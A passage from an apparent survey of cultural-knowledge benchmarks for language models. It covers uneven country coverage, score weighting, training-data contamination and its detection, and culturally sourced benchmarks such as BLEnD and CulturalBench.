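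The median country on the list of 104 has about 200 statements, and the United States has around 200 times as many. Fourteen countries have none, including Iceland, Jamaica and Kuwait. Lack of text can't be the whole explanation, since Wikipedia has plenty on Iceland and Jamaica, and one of the published test items is about Kuwait City. Iran has a third as many statements as Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people. The software probably failed to match some place names to their countries. The country counts add up to about 141,000, more than the 127,000 general cultural statements in the whole collection, so some statements must count towards more than one country or come from an earlier stage of filtering.

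If the test set sampled every country's statements at the same rate, about 8%, Laos would have 16 test items and the United States more than 3,300. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error of its accuracy would be 10 percentage points for Laos and 0.7 for the United States. A group with six statements would have at least a 50% chance of having no test items.

When detail about a culture is missing, a benchmark builder can use a broader label instead. Pawar and colleagues warn that datasets covering many cultures can flatten identities and erase boundaries in this way, and that this generally happens to under-represented cultures.

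### How averages are weighted

Most benchmarks report one score over all items, which weights each country by its number of items. In the CultureAtlas list, the United States and India together have 43% of the statements. A model that got 90% right on those two countries and 60% everywhere else would score 73% over all items, but 61% if every country with at least one document counted equally.

The weighting also affects how much developers gain from improving a model on a particular country. Raising a model's score on the United States by ten points raises its overall score by three points. The same improvement on Laos adds about a hundredth of a point.

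### Scores by resource level

Fung and colleagues did break their results down, into high-resource countries (such as the United States, China, France, Spain and Japan), mid-resource ones (such as Türkiye, Egypt and Iran) and low-resource ones (such as Laos, Bhutan, Congo and Serbia). These are the F-scores, from models now long out of date:

| Model | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 59.8 | 56.6 | 33.5 |
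| Llama 2 7B, chat with human-preference training | 39.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 66.3 | 69.3 | 29.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat with human-preference training | 28.3 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 58.6 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| ChatGPT | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 |

Two of the seven models did much worse on low-resource countries, while the other five either hardly changed or improved. Llama 2 7B's F1 score fell from 59.8 to 33.5, but its precision and recall suggest a smaller gap in knowledge. Its precision stayed at 87%, while its recall dropped from 45.6% to 20.7%. If half the items at each level are true, it accepted 7% of the false statements about high-resource countries and 3% of those about low-resource ones, so it answered "true" less often to both true and false statements about countries like Laos and Bhutan. Its accuracy would then have fallen from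 about 69% to 59%, much less than the 26-point drop in F1.

The version of the same model trained on human preferences had the same pre-training corpus, but its score was about the same at every level. If the corpus had simply lacked the facts, both versions' scores should have fallen. This comparison is not decisive, because the preference-trained version recognised only 26% to 28% of the true statements at any level, so its score had little room to fall.

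Several features of the test would produce flat scores for Vicuna 13B and ChatGPT even if the models didn't know all the cultures equally well. The flat scores could also mean that these models knew lower-resource cultures about as well as the others, which may be true for facts that appear on Wikipedia.

Because of how items are selected, the test covers the best-documented part of Lao culture. A custom enters only if somebody has described it on Wikipedia and it has passed the filters. The models may have trained on the same pages. The test omits customs that nobody has written about, where the gap in the models' knowledge should be widest.

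The invented false statements are another possible cause. If a model can recognise them by their wording, it can probably do so as easily for Bhutan as for France. ChatGPT's score was also close to the ceiling set by the labels, which left little room for differences between cultures.

The grouping is doubtful because Fung and colleagues assigned countries by economic development, reasoning that it affects how much text is available. Serbia counts as low-resource and Türkiye as mid-resource, although the Serbian and Turkish Wikipedias both have about 712,000 articles. Putting well-documented countries in the low group would hide a gap between the groups. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (2026) proposes a more direct rule. A language is low-resource if it ranks in the bottom quarter for both articles and entries in structured databases such as Wikidata, and high-resource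 if it ranks in the top quarter for both. Most languages are classed as medium, and several fit no category, presumably because the two measures disagree. The rule applies to languages, so a benchmark builder would still need another step to classify a country such as Congo, where much of the writing is in French.

The results table gives no item counts for the three levels, so a reader can't tell whether a difference of a point or two is meaningful. The levels also don't cover the whole test. Vicuna 13B's precision was 67.4% overall but higher at each level (68.9%, 69.4% and 67.8%), which is possible only if some items belong to no level.

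### Repairs at the source

Common Crawl has tried to correct the imbalance at the source. Its Web Languages Project, launched in December 2024, asks speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for the crawler to visit. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, later reported that 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still small compared with the two billion pages in each crawl. The project also can't help with customs that nobody has put online.

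Benchmark builders can't use Common Crawl's language labels to find pages in languages that its labelling software doesn't recognise, even if those pages are in the archive. The software recognises 160 languages, while Wikipedia alone has 348 active editions. In early 2026 Common Crawl and its partners released a test for language-identification software. The test covers 109 languages, with more than 350,000 lines of text labelled by communities of speakers, and should make mistakes like the Bosnian one easier to catch.

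The most obvious improvement for benchmark builders is to read local-language pages, since the 2018 study shows that much local material has no English version. But the benefit depends on what the local edition contains. It should be large for Japanese or Korean. For Swahili, builders would do well to exclude articles with the translation tool's tag, which is easy to check, and for Waray they would have to exclude most of the edition.

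### Quotas and separate scores

A quota gives each culture the same number of items, so the largest can't dominate the average. It works only if the smallest culture has enough items. Shen and colleagues had to cut every country down to the number of items they had for Kenya, and cutting to the smallest culture discards most of the data. Setting a minimum instead excludes most of the cultures. The minimum that Khanuja and colleagues set for each country excluded all of Africa except Egypt.

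Filling a quota from the same source can also lower quality. CANDLE has so little on clothing that meeting a quota of 20 clusters for a typical country would require accepting material the filters rejected. A model's lower score on clothing might then reflect worse items.

Quotas also force a choice between breadth and precision. With 10,000 items, a builder can give 100 countries 100 items each, and the score of a model that gets 80% right will have a standard error of 4 points per country. If the builder divides the same items among 2,557 groups, each group gets about four, and the standard error rises to 20 points, which is too large to measure accuracy on any one group usefully.

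Reporting separate scores for each group takes almost no extra work, since the builder already has the labels. To be useful, the scores need to come with the number of items and a margin of error, plus two averages, one that counts groups equally and one that counts items equally. Scores can also be separated for groups within a country. Llama 2 7B had an F-score of 35.0 on CultureAtlas items that apply throughout a country, but 22.1 on those specific to a province or city. It scored 27.5 on items about particular ethnic groups, against 35.5 on those that hold across groups. Some of these differences may again arise because the model tends not to answer "true", which precision and recall for each group would show.

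None of this adds a custom that the sources lack. Wider coverage is one of the two most common proposals for future work in the papers that Chakraborty and colleagues surveyed, but they already count more than 100 datasets of cultural knowledge and fewer than 20 systems that improve it. They recommend working on the systems, and reusing existing methods of generating data where new data is necessary. That seems right for a well-documented culture, but for one with four food clusters, running another pipeline over the same pages would mostly return the same four, and the builder would have to ask people instead.

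## How benchmark items overlap with training data

Benchmark builders collect customs from web pages that models also train on. CANDLE takes its sentences from C4, a standard pre-training corpus, and summarises a cluster only if it contains at least three sentences. Training on all of C4 therefore exposes a model to every summarised assertion at least three times in some wording. CultureAtlas similarly draws on Wikipedia, which models also train on.

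Source overlap means that the training data contain the page an item was based on, while item leakage means that they contain the item itself, whether word for word, paraphrased or translated. For example, a benchmark item might ask where Icelandic babies nap, based on a travel blog about parents who let their babies nap outdoors in the cold. If the training data contain the blog, there is source overlap. If they also contain a benchmark file with the question and its answer, the item has leaked. Contamination covers item leakage, but it covers source overlap only where the overlap distorts scores, which is harder to determine.

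### Four routes into the training data

Benchmark items most often overlap with training data through the web pages they were built from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's account of six open models from MBZUAI, lists Wikipedia as a source of Arabic training text and C4 as a source of Hindi training text. Anyone who builds a benchmark from either source can assume that most models were trained on many of the same pages, but not all of them, because developers filter web data before training.

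A released benchmark can also end up in the training data. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced leaked items to online quizzes, to blogs and papers that quote a question as an example, and to newer benchmarks built from older ones. Reusing older benchmarks is common in cultural work. NormViz (2026), the benchmark of norms in images, uses released benchmarks as seeds, CulTrace turned CANDLE's assertions into questions, and NORMCRAFT reused CultureBank's advice scenarios. Each reuse puts the old items into another set of public files, often in new words, so a developer who removes one benchmark from the training data may miss the benchmarks built from it.

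Translation also multiplies copies. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated a sample of about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages to make training data for languages that have little. If one of those documents quotes a test question, the question may now exist in 36 more versions. K2-Horizon's training data include question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from English web pages and software then translated into nine other languages.

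Synthetic training data are the newest source of overlap, and make up about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training text. To produce part of this data, the K2 Team collected about 6 million questions and retrieved eight web documents for each from an index of 994 million. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then used the retrieved documents to write 1.1 billion new texts, or about 180 per question, in forms such as lesson plans, legal memoranda and documentary scripts. This process could turn a single page about Bhutanese weddings into dozens of different documents, none of which repeats a sentence from the original.

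Synthetic training text can overlap with a benchmark even when the two share no source page. If a benchmark builder asks GPT-OSS-120B for wedding customs, it will probably produce many of the same statements it has already generated in other models' training data. The circularity of model-written tests therefore extends to models trained on the writer's output, even if they had no part in writing the test.

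### Is it a fault to have read the source?

Nobody can deduce that tofu pudding is sweet in southern China, whereas a good student can solve an arithmetic problem without having seen it before. People learn customs by growing up with them or by being told, and a model learns them by reading. On this view, a model that remembers from a web page that the pudding is sweet has done what the benchmark's builder hoped, and a cultural benchmark whose sources had no overlap with the training data would mostly test guessing.

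An experiment by Idahl and colleagues supports this view. They trained four small models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Two learned from pages written by Norwegians, and two from translated English pages. The models trained on translated text did well on standard benchmarks, but those trained on native text scored higher throughout training on completing Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster, probably because English pages contain little about Norway. However, some of the lead on the quiz could be due to item leakage. The quizzes may be on Norwegian web pages, and the contamination check that Idahl and colleagues describe covers the English documents, not the native Norwegian ones.

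When benchmark items and training data share sources, a model can score well by recalling a sentence rather than applying knowledge of a custom. GPT-3.5 would have passed an item asking whether tipping is common in Japan, despite its mistake in the Tokyo restaurant scene. Recall is especially easy when an item hides one word in a sentence taken from the web, because this is close to the pre-training task. RoBERTa improved on StereoKG's hidden-word test after further training on the collection's source sentences, but the gain may have come from recall.

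*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether overlap with training data raises scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the best continuation of a short passage. Many of the passages come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and the correct continuation is the text that came next in the guide. For 19% of the WikiHow items, the training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models, contain the last sentence of the passage followed by the correct continuation. The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 76.7% on those items and 72.4% on all the WikiHow items.

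That 4.3-point difference overstates the benefit of training on the page. Seven other models, most trained on different mixtures, also did better on the matched items, by 0.5 to 2.6 points (1.6 on average), so those items may be easier. Subtracting the average leaves 2.7 points for OLMo 2, which would add about half a point to its WikiHow score because only 19% of the items matched. The other models may also have been trained on some of the same guides, in which case the true effect is larger. Godey and colleagues conclude that ability and indirect leakage are hard to separate, and recommend testing models on sources other than those they train on.

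That recommendation suits HellaSwag, which is meant to test common sense, better than it suits a test of customs. For customs, the wording of the item seems to matter more than whether the model has seen the page. A model only has to recognize the text to answer an item that repeats the page, but it has to apply what it read to answer one that asks what a guest in Tokyo should do with the change.

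True-or-false tests have a further problem, because their true statements overlap with training data more than their false ones do. Models were probably trained on the Wikipedia pages behind CultureAtlas's true statements, while its invented false statements may appear nowhere. A model could do well by answering "true" to any statement that resembles its training data, which is another possible reason for ChatGPT's high score. Such a resemblance is some evidence that a custom exists, but a model answering this way would also accept popular misconceptions.

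### When one culture's items are memorised more often

Overlap distorts comparisons most when it is uneven. Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen items correctly for each of two cultures, so its knowledge of the two is equal. It has also memorised some of the test, and it always gets memorised items right. If $m$ is the memorised share and $u$ the accuracy on unseen items, the score is

$$s = m + (1-m)\,u$$

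In an invented example, a model answers all memorised items correctly and 60% of the rest. If half of the items for a higher-resource culture are memorised, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6$, or 80%. If 5% of the items for a lower-resource culture are memorised, the score is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.6$, or 62%. Memorisation alone produces this 18-point gap, but a reader would take it for a gap in cultural knowledge. The mechanism is plausible because customs from well-documented cultures appear on more pages and in more quizzes. Contamination is therefore a possible cause of score gaps between higher-resource and lower-resource cultures.

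If the builder knew the memorised share $m$, they could calculate the real accuracy as $u = (s-m)/(1-m)$. In practice a search finds only some of the memorised items. Suppose it finds half of them in each culture and the builder deletes those. Of the first culture's 100 items, 75 remain, 25 of them memorised, and the model scores 55 out of 75, or 73%. For the second culture it scores 61%. Two-thirds of the false gap between the cultures remains, although the builder can truthfully report having cleaned the test.

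### Searching for copied text

Most searches for leaked items look for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) flags an item if any run of 13 words from it also appears in the training data. K2-Horizon's scan starts from a shared run of eight tokens, extends the match as far as possible, and computes a score that gives rare phrases more weight. The scan removes the whole document if the score reaches 0.85.

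Xu and colleagues measure how much of an item appears in the corpus instead of looking for a single run. Their software cuts the item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece beginning at each word, and counts the pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus. If $S$ is the set of pieces, the overlap ratio is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{pieces in } S \text{ that occur at least once in the corpus}}{|S|}$$

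An item is "clean" if its overlap is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" from 80%. A compressed index makes this check practical because it takes up only 44% as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues used it to make 46 terabytes of text searchable.

Both methods are good at finding exact copies and poor at finding anything else. Take this statement as a test item: "Married people in southern China give red envelopes at Chinese New Year to unmarried people, most of them children." It has 19 words and 115 characters, which gives seven runs of 13 words and 11 pieces of 50 characters. Suppose the training data contain one of three versions of it, and that no other page contains any of the same pieces:

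| Version in the training data | 13-word runs found | 50-character pieces found | Xu and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 7 of 7 | 11 of 11 (100%) | Dirty |
| Same sentence, with "Lunar" for "Chinese" | 0 of 7 | 2 of 11 (18%) | Clean |
| "In the south of China, couples hand out hongbao at the Spring Festival, mainly to kids and to anyone still single." | 0 of 7 | 0 of 11 (0%) | Clean |

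The paraphrase in the last row reveals the whole answer, but both checks miss it, and they would also miss a translation. More surprisingly, they miss the original sentence if one word near the middle is changed. A search for eight-word runs would find that version, because four such runs survive the change, but it would still miss the paraphrase. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its scan won't find paraphrased or translated items.

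Short cultural assertions are a particular problem for both methods. "Japanese diners do not tip" has only five words and 26 characters, so neither method as defined can search for it, since one needs a 13-word run and the other a 50-character piece. CANDLE's rules favour short sentences, so many of its assertions must be close to or below these limits. Using shorter runs would make these assertions searchable, but the search would then also flag travel pages that mention tipping. Xu and colleagues already had some false matches of this kind, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which turned up in an unrelated dialogue.

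A match also doesn't show how the text got into the training data. If a benchmark item repeats a sentence from Wikipedia, a search will find that sentence whether the training data contains the article or the benchmark file. To find out which, researchers have to inspect the matching document or search for text the benchmark's builder added, such as the wrong answer options.

### Testing the model instead of the corpus

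Few developers release their training data, so researchers also look for signs of memorisation in the models themselves. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a test based on how seeing one benchmark question affects a model's ability to predict the next. If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the example usually improves the model's predictions because the model learns something about the style. A model that has already memorised the benchmark learns nothing from the example, which may disrupt its recall.

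CoDeC first measures how well the model predicts the text of an item $x$ on its own, as the average log-probability of its tokens. It then puts another item from the same benchmark in front and measures again. The change is

$$\Delta(x) = \text{logprob}_{\text{with example}}(x) - \text{logprob}_{\text{alone}}(x)$$

and the contamination score is the share of the $N$ items for which the example made things worse:

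$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

Suppose an item has an average log-probability of −2.1 alone and −1.8 after an example (invented figures). The change is +0.3, so the item doesn't count towards the score. If a model has memorised the item and the log-probability falls from −0.4 to −0.7, the change is −0.3 and the item counts. If the log-probability falls for 850 out of 1,000 items, the score is 85%.

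Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. It scored a dataset the model was trained on higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best older method they tested. The comparison may have been a little easy, because the two groups of datasets differed in more than whether the model had been trained on them. The training datasets included large uniform collections such as scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news.

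Unlike a text search, CoDeC also reacts when a model has trained on cropped or otherwise altered copies of a benchmark, so it is the only one of the three methods that might catch the paraphrased red-envelope example. But a high score doesn't show how the material reached the model. It may mean that the model trained on closely related text, and Zawalski and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data. A model that has learned Wikipedia well might score high on a benchmark made from Wikipedia sentences without having trained on the benchmark itself.

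One paper treats a contamination score above 80% as a warning. Most datasets a model hasn't seen score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially when their items are so varied that one tells the model little about the next. A benchmark that covers both Danish birthdays and Kenyan greetings may well be that varied. The paper therefore recommends comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

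CoDeC needs about 100 items for a stable score, so it suits a whole benchmark but not the cultures with the fewest items. It also needs the probability of every token, so it works on open models but not on models that return only text.

Rewording the questions can test for memorisation without using the model's probabilities. If a model has memorised the wording, its accuracy should drop when the words change and the answer doesn't. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used GPT-4o to reword 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. They tested six models, since overtaken by newer ones. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded questions, and Qwen3-235B dropped from 83.3% to 69.8%.

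Comparing scores on original and reworded questions is a sound way to test for contamination, but this evidence is weak. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points. A reworded question may also be harder or less clear than the original. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the set-up. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions and scored nearly nine points higher on them than on the originals.

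Reddy and Karmakar also hid one word of each question and had the models fill it in. The models gave the exact word 47.4% of the time on average. The paper compares this with a chance rate of nearly zero, but that baseline assumes that every word is equally likely. Anyone who knows English and has heard of the custom can guess the missing word in "Married people give red ___ at Chinese New Year". On cultural items, it would therefore be hard to use this probe to distinguish memory of the test from knowledge of the culture.

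### What the audits found

Researchers have audited the most popular benchmarks several times, with results that seem to contradict one another. The table shows the share of items flagged in two of those benchmarks:

| Audit | Text searched | What counts as a match | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Up to a million documents from DCLM, a filtered web corpus | Any run of 13 words | 0.64% | 0.11% |
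| Xu and colleagues | 17 terabytes of DCLM | At least 80% of 50-character pieces | 27.7% | 0% |
| Godey and colleagues | OLMo 2's training data, which include DCLM text | The exact question, or for HellaSwag the end of the passage plus the right continuation | 24% | 19% of WikiHow items |
| Reddy and Karmakar | Top five web search results | At least 30% of eight-word runs, plus the answer | 13.8% | not tested |

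Kim and colleagues have the most lenient rule but found the least overlap in MMLU. This must be because of the amount of text they searched. A million documents is a tiny part of DCLM, so a question copied on only a few websites will usually be missing from the sample. The same thing happens with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Kim and colleagues flagged 0.08% of its items on DCLM, while Xu and colleagues flagged 32.6%. A low rate from a sample is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

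The amount of contamination found in a benchmark can depend heavily on which text is searched for. In HellaSwag, Xu and colleagues found no dirty items and Godey and colleagues found many, probably because Xu's team searched for the question and Godey's team searched for a passage joined to its correct continuation. Someone auditing a cultural benchmark would face the same choice. Searching for the question tests for item leakage, while searching for the sentence that contains the answer comes closer to testing for source overlap.

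Kim and colleagues searched samples of four corpora, including C4, for items from 12 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks had match rates below 0.3% in every sample. The other three had their highest rates in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational pages: 11.25% for BoolQ, 4.91% for SciQ and 1.39% for MMLU. Kim and colleagues attribute the matches to encyclopedic passages rather than leaked answers.

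Overlap between BoolQ's passages and training data is fairly harmless, because every model is given the passage with the question, and the passage doesn't include the yes-or-no label. The same kind of overlap could matter much more in a cultural benchmark made from Wikipedia, which normally leaves out the source page, so that only a model trained on the page can benefit from it.

Overlap rates for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, can vary widely between corpora. Xu and colleagues checked its passages, not its questions, so their figures mostly reflect overlap with the source articles. They found 40.1% of the passages in DCLM, 2.7% in a Common Crawl release from January 2025, and 33.0% in the next release, so an audit of the January release alone would have missed nearly all of the overlap.

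Across all the benchmarks, the question and the correct answer both appeared in benchmark form for 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM and 58% of those in the January crawl. The question appeared without its answer for another 30.2% of the dirty items in the January crawl.

Quality filters can make leakage worse. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of about 1% of MMLU questions in the training data of the first OLMo model, compared with 24% for OLMo 2. To find out why, they mixed 35 benchmark items into nearly 100,000 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with several quality filters. The DCLM filter, which helped select OLMo 2's data, placed every MMLU item in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, leaked items like these become 20 times as common in the training data.

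The filter's training examples of good text include popular posts from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, one of the five forums that gave CultureBank the most relevant comments. The filter may therefore favour text like CultureBank's sources, and raise source overlap along with item leakage.

Developers have little reason to be strict about removing benchmark items from training data. Godey and colleagues decided not to remove them because they would be competing with models whose developers hadn't done so either. *K2-Horizon* describes a more thorough effort, in which the K2 Team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and removed 88,625 documents. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches. But the team removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reports. None of those tests knowledge of customs, so leaked copies of a cultural benchmark would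 have stayed in the data.

Rare, exact copies of benchmark items in training data may make little difference to a small model's scores. Idahl and colleagues flagged 34,969 of their 155 million English documents for such copies, or about 0.02% (they give 0.0002%, apparently by mistake). They trained one small model with the flagged documents and another without, and the two performed alike on five benchmarks throughout training. The experiment doesn't show how paraphrases affect scores, because the search couldn't flag them and both models would have trained on them.

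Training on text with vocabulary similar to a benchmark's can raise scores even when the text contains no copied items. Kim and colleagues trained one set of models on random documents from DCLM and another on the 20% of documents whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks. The selected documents raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 62.5%. To rule out contamination, they removed every document that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark, then selected again and retrained. The advantage over random documents fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points. A cultural benchmark worded like Wikipedia may therefore favour models trained on a lot of encyclopedic text, even on customs whose pages were not in their training data.

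These audits concentrate on general knowledge, reading, maths and code. Kim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and *K2-Horizon* report no results for benchmarks of customs, so they provide no leakage rate for CultureAtlas or CultureBank. Item leakage is probably lower for cultural benchmarks than for MMLU, because fewer websites have a reason to copy them. Their source overlap should be much higher, since builders took the items from the web. Measuring the leakage wouldn't be hard, because Xu and colleagues run a public monitoring page where anyone can submit a benchmark for checking.

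### Duplicate checks, fresh items and withheld tests

A check for exact duplicates takes little compute and is worth running, but a clean result doesn't prove that the benchmark is uncontaminated. The right response to a match depends on the benchmark. For a maths test, a developer can delete the matching documents from the training data and lose almost nothing. But if an item repeats a sentence from a web page about a Bhutanese custom, deleting that page removes one of the few places where the model could have learned the custom. Deleting such pages would hurt lower-resource cultures most, so it would be better for the benchmark builder to change the item instead.

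Writing fresh items avoids leakage for a while. Xu and colleagues found none of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, in corpora that ended in 2020 and 2022, but they found three in the January 2025 crawl. Cultural items should last longer if they attract less attention, but any public benchmark will need replacing eventually, and each new set costs money to write. Running the old pipeline on new pages is cheaper, but a 2026 page about red envelopes mostly repeats older pages, often in similar words.

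A new question about an old custom still depends on what the model has read, so writing new items doesn't remove source overlap, and for customs it doesn't need to. New items can separate the custom from its published wording. A builder could take 200 published items, have people from the culture write a new situation for each that depends on the same custom, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 85% on the published items and 60% on the new situations, it may have memorised sentences that it can't apply. The situations could also be harder, so the builder would need to test them on people who know the customs.

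Withholding the test set prevents people from copying it into quizzes and new benchmarks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. This is a serious loss for cultural items. If an item wrongly implies that people in southern India don't eat rice with chutney, a reader from there can catch the error only if the item is public. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so a withheld set stays private only if the company agrees not to train on the questions.

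A common compromise is to publish half of the items and withhold the rest. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably memorised some of it. Equal scores don't rule out contamination, because training on the public half can teach a model the format and recurring patterns of the whole benchmark. When Zawalski and colleagues trained models on part of MMLU, CoDeC also gave high contamination scores to MMLU questions that the models had never seen. If the same generator wrote the false statements in both halves, a model that has learned to recognise its style from the public items can also use that style to identify false statements in the withheld ones.

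## Benchmarks written or checked by people from the culture

A test built from customs already described online can reveal little about customs nobody has described. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead asked residents of 16 countries and regions about everyday matters such as school meals and street food, then put the same questions to language models.

On BLEnD, where local people supply the answers, GPT-3.5 got 64.7% of the English questions right for China, 40.0% for Ethiopia and 38.5% for Northern Nigeria, a gap of about 25 points between China and the other two. On CultureAtlas, whose items come from Wikipedia, ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 models in its early versions, did almost equally well on high-resource and low-resource countries. The two benchmarks use different scoring, so their absolute scores aren't comparable.

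### The same questions in every country

Myung and colleagues had at least two native speakers per place write 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. They then removed duplicates and questions that made sense for only one country, which left 500 templates. Five local people answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers. If someone didn't know the answer, the researchers asked another person.

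Some of the answers would be hard to find with a web pipeline. When asked about popular street food, four Ethiopians named chips, and all five Azerbaijanis named doner kebab. Few people would write a web page about Ethiopians eating chips, and CANDLE would rank such a statement low because it is true of many countries. The templates are instead weaker on customs found in only one place, which can appear as answers, as the festival of Bihu does for Assam in India, but never as the subject of a question.

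A model's reply counts as correct if it contains any answer that any of the local people gave. These are some of GPT-4's scores, in per cent, from 2024:

| Place | Asked in the local language | Asked in English | Accepted answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2 | 83.2 | 4.38 |
| South Korea | 81.0 | 69.7 | 2.83 |
| China | 77.3 | 70.9 | 4.08 |
| Iran | 73.0 | 65.5 | 3.64 |
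| North Korea | 49.3 | 46.6 | 3.64 |
| Assam | 49.1 | 54.1 | 4.65 |
| Northern Nigeria | 45.9 | 37.7 | 2.71 |
| Ethiopia | 25.9 | 46.0 | 2.55 |

The score gap between the United States and Ethiopia is 57 points, but about a third of it disappears when the Ethiopian questions are in English, so that part is probably due to weak Amharic. The scoring may account for some of the rest, since fewer answers are accepted for Ethiopia than for the United States. It can't be the main reason, though, because scores are low for Assam, which has the most accepted answers, and high for South Korea, which has few.

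GPT-4's wrong answers often named something famous. Reviewers judged 48% of its mistakes about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. It repeatedly answered food questions about West Java with seblak, one of the region's best-known dishes, and it mostly answered questions about North Korea as a South Korean would.

BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version, in which the wrong options are real answers from other countries. This avoids the invented customs that make CultureAtlas doubtful. But BLEnD's 37,557 multiple-choice questions all come from the same 500 templates, each of which can be repeated with different wrong options. Iran's 2,135 holiday questions come from at most 92 templates, an average of at least 23 questions per template, so a model that is wrong about one Iranian holiday may lose many points for it.

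*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 33 pairings of a language and a place. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer sets, and no ranked team in the accompanying competition beat that. Its scores ranged from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. For Ireland, it scored 60.0% in English and 41.0% in Irish. Answers had to match a reference answer exactly after software removed differences such as accents and word endings, so some correct answers in unexpected words were probably marked wrong.

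### Questions revised until a model fails

Contributors to *CulturalBench* used one model to help write questions and another to test how hard they were. A contributor described a situation, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues, and the first model turned it into a question with four options. GPT-3.5 then answered the question, and the contributor could revise it to make it harder, for instance by adding "not" or including a wrong option that would be right in the United States.

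In a pilot, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 50.0% over ten rounds of revision. Some of the added difficulty may come from the wording, since a model that can answer a plain question about a custom can still fail one that includes "not". The instructions also asked contributors what makes their culture so different from mainstream American culture. That steers people towards contrasts, as the culture-shock hashtags did for CultureBank, and away from everyday things such as chips.

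Contributors wrote over 3,600 questions, and the researchers kept just over 3,000 that concerned a particular region. Five people from each region then answered the questions about that region. They could choose several options, mark a question as unanswerable or say they didn't know. The benchmark contains only the 1,696 questions for which at least four of the five chose the same answer.

CulturalBench comes in two formats. In the Easy one, a model picks one of four options. In the Hard one, it sees each option separately, answers true or false, and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. These are scores from the June 2025 version:

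| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.1 | 34.5 |
| People | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.25 |

The researchers attribute the drop to guessing on the Easy format. Some evidence supports this, since software that ignored the question and picked the option whose embedding was closest to the country's name scored 40.4%. But much of the drop comes from requiring four correct judgements per question on the Hard format. If a model's errors are independent and it gets each judgement right with probability $p$, its Hard score is $p^4$. For o1, $p = 0.614^{1/4} \approx 0.885$, almost the same as its Easy score.

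The comparison with people is also uneven. The human score is the same in both formats, presumably because people answered only once, with all four options in view. If the score comes from the five people who checked each question, it was bound to be high, because the researchers had dropped the questions on which those people disagreed.

Questions with several correct answers separate models from people more clearly. Models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on the 142 with more than one, a gap of 28.7 points, compared with 6.1 points for people.

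Newer models still score lower on harder formats and harder questions. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tests, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% on a hard version of CulturalBench even after cultural training. On *CultureForest*, GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on the easy questions and 51.3% on the hard ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, scored 96.0% on the easy questions, so these no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

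### Experts, rubrics and OpenAI's own models

IndQA covers a single country in far more depth. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025), 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Odia, Tamil and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The experts include a chess grandmaster, a Kannada dictionary editor and a professor who studies Odishan temples. Everyday life is one of ten domains, which also include literature, law and architecture, so the benchmark focuses more on scholarly knowledge than BLEnD does.

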